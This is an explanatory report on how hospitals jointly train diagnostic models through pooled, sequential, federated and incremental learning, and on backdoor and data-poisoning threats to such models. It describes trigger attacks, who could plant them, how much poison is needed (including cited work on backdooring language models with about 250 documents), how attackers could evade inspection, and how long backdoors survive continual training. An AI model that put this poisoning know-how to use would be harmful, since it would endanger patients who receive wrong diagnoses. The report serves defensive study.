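# Security risks of collaborative medical diagnosis built on incremental learning across hospitals

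## How do hospitals train one diagnostic model together, and why does it keep learning?

In collaborative medical diagnosis, several hospitals contribute to one computer model, which then helps clinicians at all of them to read scans or to estimate a patient's risk of disease. The model is usually a neural network: a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the diagnoses attached to example patients. Hospitals differ from one another and change over time, so the group often wants to go on training as new data arrive. Incremental learning, which many papers call continual learning, means training one model on datasets that arrive one after another, without starting again. Each round in the sequence is a stage, often on a single hospital's data. (Papers tend to call it a task.)

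This arrangement depends on trust, because every participant (a hospital or other body that supplies data or model updates) can influence the model the others rely on. In most versions, the others cannot inspect that participant's data. A dishonest participant, or an intruder in an honest one's computers, can therefore plant a backdoor, which is a fault that has no effect until an image contains a particular signal.

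### Why one hospital is not enough

In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy a hospital loses by training a model alone. They took brain scans from a public collection, grouped them by the ten institutions that had contributed them, and trained networks to tell tumour from healthy tissue. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the model's outline of a tumour overlaps with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (an exact match). Models trained on a single institution's data averaged 0.733 on patients from the whole group. The model from the institution with the most data scored 0.824, while the model from one of the smallest contributors scored 0.628.

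One hospital's data is limited in variety as well as size. Its patients resemble each other more than patients in general do, and they are examined with the same machines. A network can learn these local quirks instead of the signs of disease. Sheller and colleagues note that such a model may do well on new patients from its own hospital but badly elsewhere, sometimes even in another department of the same hospital.

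A model that performs well at first can also become outdated. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines data drift as a change over time in the data a deployed model receives. Its glossary lists shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods among the causes.

Differences between hospitals can be large enough for a fairly simple statistical test to detect. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, compared intensive-care records from two hospitals on 34 measurements and tested how well a drift score could distinguish new batches of patients at the first hospital from batches at the second. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.82 with 25 patients per batch and 1.00 with 100 or more. This comparison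 was between two hospitals rather than within one hospital over time, but a model that moves from hospital to hospital encounters this kind of difference.

### Three ways to train together

In **pooled training**, the hospitals send their data to one host, which trains the model on all of it and returns the finished version. The host can therefore inspect every scan and label, while the hospitals see only the finished model. Sheller and colleagues describe this as the usual way for hospitals to collaborate, but say it works poorly for large or international groups because of concerns about privacy and data ownership. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and privacy laws in China and California as reasons why moving patient data between institutions has become impractical. Incremental learning becomes relevant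 when a new hospital's batch reaches the host. The host can retrain from scratch on all the data, if it still has the old records and the right to use them, or continue training the existing model on the new batch alone.

In **sequential training**, one hospital trains the model on its own patients and passes the weights to the next, which continues the training, until every hospital has had a turn. The patient data stay at each hospital. Each hospital sees the model as it arrives, but nobody outside a hospital sees its patients or observes its training. This is inherently incremental learning, since each hospital's training is a new stage. Some groups send the model around several times and train it briefly at each hospital.

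**Federated learning** also keeps the data at home, but the hospitals train at the same time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, break it into four steps:

1. A central server sets up the model and the training settings.
2. The selected hospitals receive the current model and train their copies on local patients.
3. They return their updated weights to the server.
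4. The server combines these into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round.

The most common way to combine the hospitals' changes is to average them. If *W* is the shared model at the start of a round and hospital *k* changes its copy by Δₖ, the new model is *W* + Σ *p*ₖΔₖ, where the shares *p*ₖ add up to 1 and may be larger for hospitals with more patients. In this basic form, the server receives a long list of numbers from each hospital but no scans, and the hospitals receive only the combined model.

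Federated learning does not by itself make a model incremental. Oh and Shin (2025), in *UniPrompt-CL*, explain that federated learning assumes all the hospitals are reachable throughout training, whereas incremental learning deals with data that arrive over time and may later become unavailable. A consortium can combine the two by running many federated rounds as one stage, then starting another stage when a hospital joins or replaces its scanners.

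Sheller and colleagues tried all of these methods on their ten institutions. In a harder test, they also left one institution out of training and scored the model on that institution's patients. The table gives the Dice scores.

| Training method | Patients from the ten institutions | Patients from an institution left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Single institution (average) | 0.733 | not applicable |
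| Pooled | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Federated | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Sequential, repeated cycles | 0.853 | 0.831 |
| Sequential, one pass | 0.825 | 0.785 |

Whether hospitals collaborate matters far more here than which method they use. Federated learning performed almost as well as training on pooled data, though it needed on average 2.26 times as many passes through the data. The score for repeated cycles is slightly optimistic because it depends on choosing a good version of the model to keep; when the version was chosen by a randomised method, the score fell to 0.824. A single sequential pass through the hospitals performed worst of the collaborative methods on unfamiliar patients, and Sheller and colleagues found that it heavily biases the model towards the last hospital to train it.

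### Forgetting, and four remedies

That tilt is an instance of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current patients. It does not account for errors on last year's patients, so nothing stops it from overwriting the weights that the old skill depended on.

One remedy adds a penalty for changing important weights. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) gives elastic weight consolidation as the standard example. After a stage, the software estimates how much each weight mattered to the model's answers. In the next stage it minimises

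new errors + λ Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ,old)²

where *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ,old is its value after the earlier stage, *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights with a small *F*ᵢ can move freely, and those with a large one stay nearly still. The method needs no old patients, only the old weights and the importance estimates. Its weak point is the estimates, which, as Oh and Shin observe, can become unreliable as models and data grow more complex.

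Replay is more direct. It keeps some old examples and mixes them into the new training, so much depends on which examples are kept. *Stable-Drift* (2025) lets the model adapt to a new hospital without any protection against forgetting, and measures how far its internal representation of each old scan moves. It then stores, for each patient, the image slices whose representations moved most. On COVID-19 scans from different hospitals, replaying these slices led to substantially less forgetting than replaying random scans.

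A third approach adds modules for the new data at each stage and freezes the old ones, so later training cannot change them. This preserves what the model has already learned, but the model may grow with every stage, which is a drawback if hospitals hope to use it for many years.

The newest of the four keeps a large, general-purpose image model fixed and learns only prompts. These are short lists of numbers, rather than written instructions, that the software feeds into the model's layers to steer its output. Oh and Shin use a base model with 86.6 million weights. At each new stage, they freeze the existing prompts and add a fifth of the original number. They trained on three collections of eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, one after another. Average accuracy was 2.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competitor with the same base model, with much less forgetting.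 The benefit of their design shrank on everyday photographs and reversed on a more varied sequence of six image collections, so the design seems better suited to the modest differences between medical datasets than to large differences.

All four remedies protect what the model has learned, whether that is a sound skill or a planted fault.

Privacy rules restrict replay the most because it requires storing old scans, which are patient data. In sequential training, the scans would have to travel with the model, which defeats the purpose of keeping the data where it was collected. Even an institution that could lawfully keep the scans may later have to delete them or may lose permission to reuse them. Penalties, frozen modules and prompts reduce the privacy risk because they pass on only numbers derived from patient data, though these numbers can still leak some information about the patients.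 Another option is to replay artificial examples instead of real ones.

### Review Learning: a test in three hospitals

*Review learning* (2022), by a team from Korean universities and hospitals, took this last route and, unlike most work in the field, went beyond simulation. The method works on health records, not images. When the model arrives at a new hospital, the software copies it and feeds the copy random numbers formatted like a patient record. It adjusts those numbers until the copy responds as strongly as it did, on average, to the previous hospital's real patients. The experiments generated 512 artificial records this way. The model then trains on these records together with the new hospital's real patients. The old copy's outputs serve as the targets for the artificial records, and the balance between old and new depends on how many patients the model has seen.

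The artificial records do not have to be realistic. A record with 0.4 in a yes-or-no field still helps the model retain what it learned earlier. But the team advises comparing artificial records with real ones before the model leaves a hospital, since nobody can make that comparison afterwards.

Before moving to real hospitals, the team built six simulated settings from two sets of records. One set covered intensive-care patients with sepsis in Boston, and the model predicted death within 30 days. The other covered 40,507 patients with type 2 diabetes at Seoul National University Hospital, and the model predicted later cardiovascular disease. The team split each set into three, four and five simulated hospitals, making the hospitals as different from each other as possible. They trained the model at one hospital after another, from smallest to largest and, in separate runs, from largest to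 smallest. They compared this method with plain sequential training, training at one hospital alone, and pooled training.

After every stage the team measured the AUROC over all the hospitals' patients. The lowest AUROC in each run shows how badly forgetting hurt the model. Review Learning raised this low point above that of plain sequential training in ten of the twelve combinations of setting and visiting order. The largest gain, from 0.543 to 0.675, came with five sepsis hospitals visited from largest to smallest. In the other two combinations the low points were equal, perhaps because both methods begin with the same model at the first hospital. The highest AUROC did not consistently improve, and plain sequential training twice reached a higher one. Review Learning limited the damage from forgetting but did not make up for keeping the data apart, since pooled training scored highest in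 all six settings.

For the real test, team members visited Seoul National University Hospital, Korea University Medical Center and Ajou Medical Center, whose security policies restricted the installation of automated software. They carried the model from one site to the next and exported files only after a security inspection. At Korea University Medical Center, the training ran on a laptop. The three institutions together held records of 106,508 patients with diabetes, and the task was again to predict cardiovascular disease.

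When the model was trained at each hospital in turn, from largest to smallest, Review Learning produced a final AUROC of 0.710, against 0.655 for plain sequential training. The difference was sharper on patients from the first hospital, whose data the model had not trained on for two stages. For these patients, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.263 with Review Learning and 0.094 without it. Review Learning improved AUROC only slightly when the order of hospitals was reversed.

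These numbers deserve some caution because the team trained each model only three times, and its reported p-value of 0.05 is the lowest that a one-sided rank test can give for three runs against three. The team also did not try any of the other remedies for forgetting, and it concedes that an AUROC of 0.710 is "not particularly large". Still, the experiment showed that hospitals with strict security and ordinary equipment can pass a model from one to the next and keep training it without moving any patient records.

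### How far hospitals use models that keep learning

Incremental learning has not spread very far among medical products on the market. The United States had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, but Afdideh and colleagues write that such devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, a 2025 review.

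Makers sometimes update locked models. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, published in July 2026, describes one such update, to Fibresolve, a device that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. Its developers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had approved in advance, and held the new version to the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Such plans are rare. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43, or 5.4%, of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. This is not a count of models that keep learning, because a device with a plan may hardly ever change, and one without a plan can still change if its maker applies again.

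Collaborative training remains mostly a research activity. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review from January 2026, found that 13% of the studies it covered reported real clinical deployment. Of the 22 studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a June 2026 review, nine used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulation. Only one tested its model on patients from a later period, which is surely the most important test for a model meant to stay in use for years.

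The realistic case today is a model that stays fixed for months or years and is then trained again. Hospitals may also build and update models for their own use, which the device figures would not count. Updating less often improves security less than one might hope, because a fault that enters during one update reaches patients as soon as that version goes into use and can remain until someone retrains or withdraws the model.

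### What a backdoor looks like

*Review learning* lists closer checks at each hospital that the data "are not poisoned" among possible improvements. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Scrambling labels to make the model worse at everything is a crude form of poisoning, and planting a backdoor is a subtler one.

Imagine that ten hospitals share a model that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "clear". Someone at one of the hospitals adds a faint pattern to the corner of some pneumonia images in the training data and changes their labels to "clear". From the thousands of untouched images the model learns to recognise pneumonia. From the altered ones it learns that the pattern means "clear", whatever the lungs look like. That learned association is the backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Months later, a patient with pneumonia whose X-ray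 carries the pattern gets a clear result. The same X-ray without the pattern gets the right one. (In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the images but leaves their labels correct, so that a radiologist who checks the labels finds no mistake.)

Two measurements describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If the model classifies 930 of 1,000 ordinary X-rays correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer. If a researcher adds the trigger to 200 X-rays that show pneumonia and the model calls 190 of them clear, the attack success rate is 95%. The test excludes healthy patients' X-rays because "clear" is the correct answer for them, so including them would inflate the rate.

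The attacker wants both numbers to be high. Nguyen and colleagues write this as a single problem, in which the attacker looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

Σ *L*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *L*(*φ*(*x*), *τ*(*y*))

Here *L* measures the model's error, *x* is an input and *y* its correct label. The function *φ* adds the trigger, and *τ* replaces the correct label with the attacker's choice. The first sum runs over ordinary inputs and keeps the model accurate on them. The second runs over poisoned inputs and installs the backdoor. A hospital can measure clean accuracy, but it cannot measure the attack success rate directly without knowing the trigger. A successful attack barely changes clean accuracy, so a good score on ordinary X-rays is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

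## Who could corrupt the shared model, and what does data sharing let them do unseen?

A backdoor does nothing until an image with the trigger reaches the model. An attacker therefore needs access to influence the training and, later, access to get the trigger into a patient's scan. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. Many people in and around a hospital have one kind of access but fewer have both, although some triggers make the second kind unnecessary.

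### Insiders, intruders, contractors and suppliers

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) treats hospital staff as the main threat. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who keep electronic health records all handle training data in their ordinary work, so they could poison the model without touching its code. Abtahi writes that their goals could include harming particular patients, sabotaging an institution, undermining a competitor, serving an ideology, and profiting from altered clinical or financial outcomes.

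Profit is probably the most believable of these motives, since fraud with medical records already exists. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to confirm tumours before it pays. Someone who controls the model's output on chosen scans could claim for a tumour that does not exist. A fraudster who submits the scan can also easily add the trigger before sending the file.

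For other insiders, it depends on the job. A technician who takes and files scans may be able to alter both the training images and later ones. A research coordinator may handle only the copies set aside for training, while a new patient's scan goes from the scanner to the image archive to the model without passing through the coordinator's hands. A cooperative patient could carry the trigger in person: NIST mentions face-recognition backdoors that respond to sunglasses or earrings. (Hospitals ask patients to remove most objects of that kind before a scan.)

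The insiders in Abtahi's analysis cannot tamper with the model once it is in use. In the radiology scenario, they need no further access because traces of the patient's demographic group, already present in some scans, trigger the backdoor. Its errors would resemble the unequal care that some groups already receive, which could delay an investigation. However, the fault affects a whole group, so the attacker cannot single out one patient.

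An outsider who breaks into a hospital's network can do what an insider does only if they gain permission to change files as well as read them. Reading files is often easy. University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress* warns that an intruder can copy or leak unencrypted medical images within minutes. Poisoning takes more patience, because the intruder has to find the images that the next training run will use, alter them without breaking anything, and either stay in the network or return later to use the trigger. An intruder who only wants money can more simply steal records and sell them at once, so a backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants a particular wrong diagnosis or a lasting hold on the system.

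Hospitals may pay outside contractors to label which images show disease, and a contractor who has been bribed or holds a grudge could change those labels. If the hospital keeps the original images and takes back only the labels, the contractor cannot add a pattern to the images. They can still mislabel images that share an existing feature, such as a visible implant, and that feature becomes a trigger that later patients may already carry. For medical language models, the equivalent job is ranking the model's answers, and Abtahi cites research in which poisoning less than 1% of the training data through such rankings was enough to plant a backdoor.

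If a radiologist assigns the labels independently, the technician, unlike the contractor, can alter an image but not its label, which leaves only a clean-label attack. NIST notes that these attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but considers them more realistic. A second radiologist who rereads some of the cases is likely to catch the contractor but very unlikely to catch the technician.

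Suppliers can corrupt a model before any hospital trains it. Many medical models start from pretrained weights, which another organisation has trained on a large collection of images, and they run on software libraries that outsiders maintain. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor, and some attacks change the structure of the network. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and pretrained models it uses. They also describe removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem.

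Abtahi names hostile states, competitors and rogue employees of the supplier as possible attackers. A state might want to plant a fault years before a conflict in which it could exploit it. But a supplier of weights normally has no access to patients' scans, so an attacker there needs an accomplice, a naturally occurring trigger, or control of another product that handles the images. Building the model in-house offers little protection, since hospitals that do so still depend on outside libraries and often on outside weights. Oh and Shin's prompt method keeps a pretrained base model frozen, so it would not change any weights that contained a supplier's backdoor.

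### What the others can inspect

The way hospitals share data determines how much a dishonest one controls and how much of its conduct anyone else can check.

| Arrangement | What a dishonest hospital controls | What others can inspect | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Its own images and labels | The host sees every image and label, and runs the training | Whatever happened to the images before upload |
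| Sequential training | Its data and one whole training stage, including the weights it passes on | The next hospital sees those weights and can test them on its own patients | The data, the labels and the training itself |
| Federated learning | Its data, its local training and the update it returns | The server sees each hospital's update in every round | The data, the labels and the local training |
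| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The same | The server sees only the sum of the updates | Each hospital's update as well |

Pooled training gives a dishonest hospital the least power, because the hospital cannot control how often training uses its images or how strongly training adjusts the model in response to them. The host can also compare images from different hospitals and retrain without the data of any hospital it suspects. However, NIST reports that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of it, and are less effective against stealthy attacks. Pooling also concentrates trust in the host, since a dishonest employee or an intruder in its computers could alter everyone's data and the finished model.

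Sequential training is at the other extreme. *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data* (Sheller, Reina and colleagues, 2018) describes a single-pass version in which each institution "may train the model however it chooses". A dishonest hospital can repeat its poisoned images as often as it likes, leave out its clean ones, or edit the weights directly. The group can agree on rules, such as the fixed number of passes at each hospital in the version with repeated cycles, but nobody outside a hospital can see whether it obeys them.

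Even routine quality checks are awkward in this arrangement. Sheller and colleagues found that accuracy could vary widely from one cycle to the next, and that the method does not support proper validation during training because the hospitals do not all hold the same version until the end. To check the model after a cycle, the hospitals must each receive an extra copy, test it, and send their results to someone who can combine them. *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning* (2023) treats sequential training as a form of "peer-to-peer federated learning". That name can mislead readers about security, because sequential training has no central server that could compare the hospitals' contributions.

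NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's weights directly. A hospital in federated learning can do either. It can train normally on poisoned images, or send an update that no honest training would have produced. Averaging with the other hospitals' updates dilutes the malicious one, but the attacker gets many attempts. In the threat model of Darzi and colleagues, a malicious hospital sees its own data, the network's design and the new shared weights in each round, so it can test whether its backdoor is in the shared model and adjust its next update.

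Secure aggregation protects patients' privacy but prevents the server from seeing individual updates. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in medical language models, lists poisoning and backdoors among the problems that remain when hospitals use this kind of protection.

### One hundred images among two thousand

Suppose a group of hospitals has 100,000 images in total. One hospital supplies 2,000 of them, and someone there has poisoned 100.

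In pooled training from scratch, the poisoned images are 0.1% of the data. If the software adjusts the weights after every 50 images, a poisoned image appears in about one in 20 adjustments, among images from the other hospitals. In sequential training, the hospital's 2,000 images make up an entire stage, so 5% of the images in that stage are poisoned, or two or three in every group of 50. The other 98,000 images are not used in that stage, so they cannot counteract the poisoned ones then.

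The same thing happens in pooled training if the host updates the model incrementally. When the host trains the existing model on the new hospital's batch alone, no other images dilute the poisoned ones, even though the host can see every image in the batch. Mixing in old examples lowers the poisoned share again, and with 2,000 replayed images from other hospitals, it would fall to 2.5%.

Federated learning falls in between. The poisoned images make up 5% of the hospital's local training data, but if the server weights hospitals by their number of images, the hospital's update counts for only 2% of the average.

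The percentages also matter to an inspector. Suppose a reviewer could recognise a poisoned image on sight. In a random sample of 50 images from the whole pool, the chance of finding at least one is about 5%. In a random sample of 50 from this hospital's batch, it is more than 90%. The host in pooled training should therefore sample every hospital separately. In sequential training and federated learning, no outsider can draw the sample at all. (A faint trigger or a clean-label attack could defeat this check in any case, because the reviewer might not recognise the images.)

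Only experiments that poison a single stage, not this arithmetic, can show whether 100 images are enough and whether they do more damage at 5% than at 0.1%. There is even an argument that the percentage hardly matters.

### Abtahi's case that a few hundred samples are enough

Abtahi drew on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to construct eight hypothetical attack scenarios in health care. The work is an analytical threat model and includes no new attack experiments. The table shows each scenario with Abtahi's estimate of how long the attack would take to discover.

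| Target | Method of attack | Estimated time to discovery | Abtahi's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | 250–300 poisoned images added through the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises clinicians | 100–200 biased feedback examples | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Scheduling software for operating rooms | Fake feedback that favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
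| Federated pathology model | Altered updates from one of 20–50 institutions | More than a year | Medium |
| Software that writes up patients' visits | 200–500 recruited patients with scripted histories | More than a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | 500–1,000 altered historical records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | 300–500 altered records | More than a year | Low |
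| Pretrained medical model from a supplier | 1,000–2,000 samples poisoned at the supplier | More than a year | Medium |

Abtahi gives a scenario high confidence only when studies relevant to health care directly support it, medium when analogous studies in related fields support it, and low when it is an extrapolation with significant uncertainty. None of the eight scenarios is rated high. None describes a model that moves from hospital to hospital either, although the pneumonia detector is regularly retrained.

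An organiser could corrupt the training data without any computer access by paying several hundred people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Software would transcribe the visits accurately, and any model later trained on those records would learn from the false histories. Abtahi estimates that recruitment would cost $20,000 to $200,000, but getting hundreds of people to keep the secret for more than a year is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

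Abtahi's central claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. In this account, the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. Training passes over the data several times, so with 250 poisoned images and three to five passes, the model encounters the trigger 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images the data also contains. By this reasoning, the 100 images in the worked example are at the bottom of the dangerous range whether they are in a pool of 100,000 or a stage of 2,000.

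The best-known evidence for this comes from a study of language models by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic (Anand, 2026, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*). The study found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, 2026). The result is striking, but it concerns models that learn from text.

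The evidence for medical images is weaker. Abtahi gives a range of 100 to 500 samples for the most common kind of image network, based largely on standard collections of everyday photographs, with some medical datasets. The range for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, rests on a 2018 paper that predates them. A few hundred images could plausibly be enough, but 100 to 500 is at best a rough guide to the threshold for diagnostic models.

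The poisoned share of the data may also matter for some triggers. Images from honest hospitals don't contain an artificial trigger pattern, so nothing in them contradicts the false association. If the trigger is a demographic group, honest hospitals also treat patients from that group, and their correctly labeled scans contradict the association. According to NIST, attacks on a whole subpopulation need a number of poisoned samples proportional to the subpopulation's size.

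If, in the worked example, a tenth of every hospital's images come from patients over 80 and all 100 poisoned images belong to this group, the full pool contains 10,000 images of such patients, of which 1% are poisoned. The hospital's own stage contains only 200, of which half are poisoned. Training on that hospital's data alone could therefore make a trigger of this kind much more effective, at least until data from the next hospital begins to correct the model.

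Abtahi's times to discovery are expert judgements, not measurements. They also vary within the paper, which gives 6 to 12 months as the common range in one place and 6 to 24 months in another. The longer estimates rest on the assumption that nobody would notice until researchers found an unexplained difference in patients' outcomes. That would take years for organ transplants, because there are few patients and their outcomes are slow to appear.

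One poisoned pretrained model from a supplier could affect an estimated 50 to 200 institutions at once. Abtahi cites as a precedent the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed an update that intruders had altered. That attack shows how widely one compromised supplier can spread harm, though it did not involve a poisoned model. If a supplier's model were poisoned, each hospital would see only a few of the resulting errors, and the supplier would have good reasons not to publicise them.

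### Does privacy law protect the attacker?

Abtahi also argues that privacy law can hinder the audits that would expose poisoning. A coordinated attack may be visible only to someone who compares many patients' records across several hospitals. Both HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restrict such comparisons. Investigators may then be unable to justify a comparison without evidence that only the comparison can provide.

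The argument is weaker than it first appears. Abtahi concedes that both laws allow some processing of patient data for health-care operations and security, and describes the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Hospitals often avoid large searches through identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. A consortium could address this caution and the paperwork involved by agreeing on an audit procedure before training starts.

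Some audits also do not require anyone to see patient data. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system in which the server discards updates that point in an unusual direction and publishes a cryptographic proof that it followed this rule. Anyone can check the proof without seeing any individual hospital's update. In tests with representative poisoning attacks, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes to produce and check at the scale of the experiments. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reviews other methods, which find malicious hospitals by testing them in groups or comparing encrypted updates.

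In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), hospitals test the shared model on their own patients' data and report the size of its errors. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the hospitals that trained in the previous round, so no one has to inspect individual updates. A good backdoor can evade this check because it leaves errors on ordinary patients unchanged.

Privacy-preserving audits are possible, but they can verify less than an inspector with access to the images could. A valid proof confirms only that the server applied its filter correctly. The filter may still have missed the poisoned update, and the images behind an accepted update may not be genuine.

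### Has anyone done it?

Searches of the web, news and research papers in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a model in clinical use. They did not cover incident databases or regulators' reports, so a less publicised case may exist. In a Karolinska Institutet interview, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi answered "No" when asked whether such attacks were already happening.

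*Incident Report*, published on the website AI Security Wire, alleges that an intruder altered between 340 and 400 chest X-rays on their way to a diagnostic model at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England. The report describes the attack as confirmed, but the searches found no confirmation from the NHS, a regulator or the press. Even if true, this would not be poisoning, because the alleged intruder changed the images the finished model received and did not interfere with its training.

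Ordinary hospital data breaches are well documented, but they differ from model poisoning. In 2024, attackers stole more than 2,000 patient records belonging to Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust, according to Healthcare Management's *Trust reveals thousands of records were stolen during cyber attack*. The trust learned the extent of the theft from its supplier, Synnovis. Such a theft exposes private information but does not change what any model learns. Poisoning becomes a risk when the intruder can also alter training images, labels or model weights, and a hospital that investigates only what left its network may never check for those changes.

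The closest evidence on medical models comes from experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training text of medical language models with misinformation. The models produced more harmful medical content, but their scores on standard tests did not consistently change.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice and hospitals rarely look for one. But attackers have also had few opportunities, since hospitals still rarely use models trained this way.

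## Why can a model designed not to forget also keep a backdoor?

A hospital that poisons one stage of training may have no influence on the next. As honest hospitals continue training the model on clean scans, it could forget the backdoor along with useful skills. This is roughly what happens in models without any protection against forgetting. Methods designed to reduce forgetting can preserve the backdoor, and some attacks exploit them.

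### Ordinary backdoors often fade

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) measured how long a backdoor lasts when the attacker poisons the data only once. They used two standard sets of tiny images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They poisoned a tenth of the data in one round of training, then updated the model repeatedly on clean images. To imitate data drift, they rotated the digits another four degrees at each update, or shifted the colours of the photographs slightly. The triggers were a small patch, a pattern blended into the whole image, and a barely visible warping.

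All three backdoors weakened as the clean updates accumulated, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. The backdoors faded faster when the data shifted more. Conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones, so a well-hidden trigger may not last as long. Backdoors from the model's initial training usually outlasted those from a later update, which would give a malicious supplier of pretrained weights an advantage over a malicious hospital that joins afterwards.

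The mathematics behind this is simple if the model's error, plotted against its weights, forms a single smooth bowl with the best weights for the clean data at the bottom. Poisoning moves the weights up the side, and clean training brings them back down. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues proved that enough clean training can bring the weights as close to the bottom as desired, and that more poison requires more of it. Real networks don't have bowl-shaped errors, and in the experiments, increasing the poison beyond a certain dose made the backdoor fade sooner, contrary to the theory.

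The experiments also seemed to offer an easy way to remove the backdoor. The researchers sharply raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, at the start of an update and then lowered it again. In most cases, a single update done this way removed the backdoor, and accuracy after 15 updates was still 99% on digits and 91% on photographs. But the test images drifted along with the training images, so these scores do not measure whether the model could still read the upright digits it had learned first. A consortium needs its model to keep working for the first hospital's patients, and large adjustments put that ability at risk too.

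A partly faded backdoor can also be harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection tool, searches for a small change to images that makes the model give the same answer almost every time, so it can miss a backdoor that works less often but still affects some patients. When Li, Bhagoji and colleagues lowered this requirement to half the time, clean models scored 2.27 on average, above the tool's alarm level of 2, so the tool raised false alarms.

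Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, looked for the same fading in a model with a remedy for forgetting. The remedy, called learning without forgetting, uses the old model's answers as extra targets during new training. They divided CIFAR-10 into five stages with two categories each and planted a backdoor in the first. They tried three standard attacks, which were a fixed patch, a trigger that varies from image to image, and a clean-label attack. In their example, the trigger made the model call a dog a cat. Heat maps showed that the trigger was at first the part of the image that most influenced the answer. After two or three further stages, the dog's face had the most influence, and all three attacks failed.

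This example makes the fading look more complete than it was. Averaged over the five stages, the same attacks still succeeded on 73% to 75% of triggered images. If they had failed completely from the fourth stage on, the average could not have exceeded 60%. The backdoors weakened but still worked on many images, which would be harmful in a hospital.

### How each remedy can protect a fault

The idea that protection against forgetting might also protect a backdoor goes back to Umer, Dawson and Polikar's *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020). They trained a network on handwritten digits in five stages, using elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. In one experiment, they poisoned 1% of the images in the last stage only, with a small grey square as the trigger. They then tested the model on digits from the first stage,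 whose training data had been clean.

In one version, the model learned to tell a different pair of digits apart at each stage. Adding the square to half of the first-stage test images cut accuracy on that stage from 96.4% to 75.1%. In another version, each stage used all ten digits but scrambled the pixels in a different way, and accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 91.4%. Umer and colleagues called the effect a "false memory", comparing it to how misleading information can distort a person's memory of an event. If the same effect occurred in a model shared by hospitals, the last hospital to train it could endanger patients at the hospital that trained it first.

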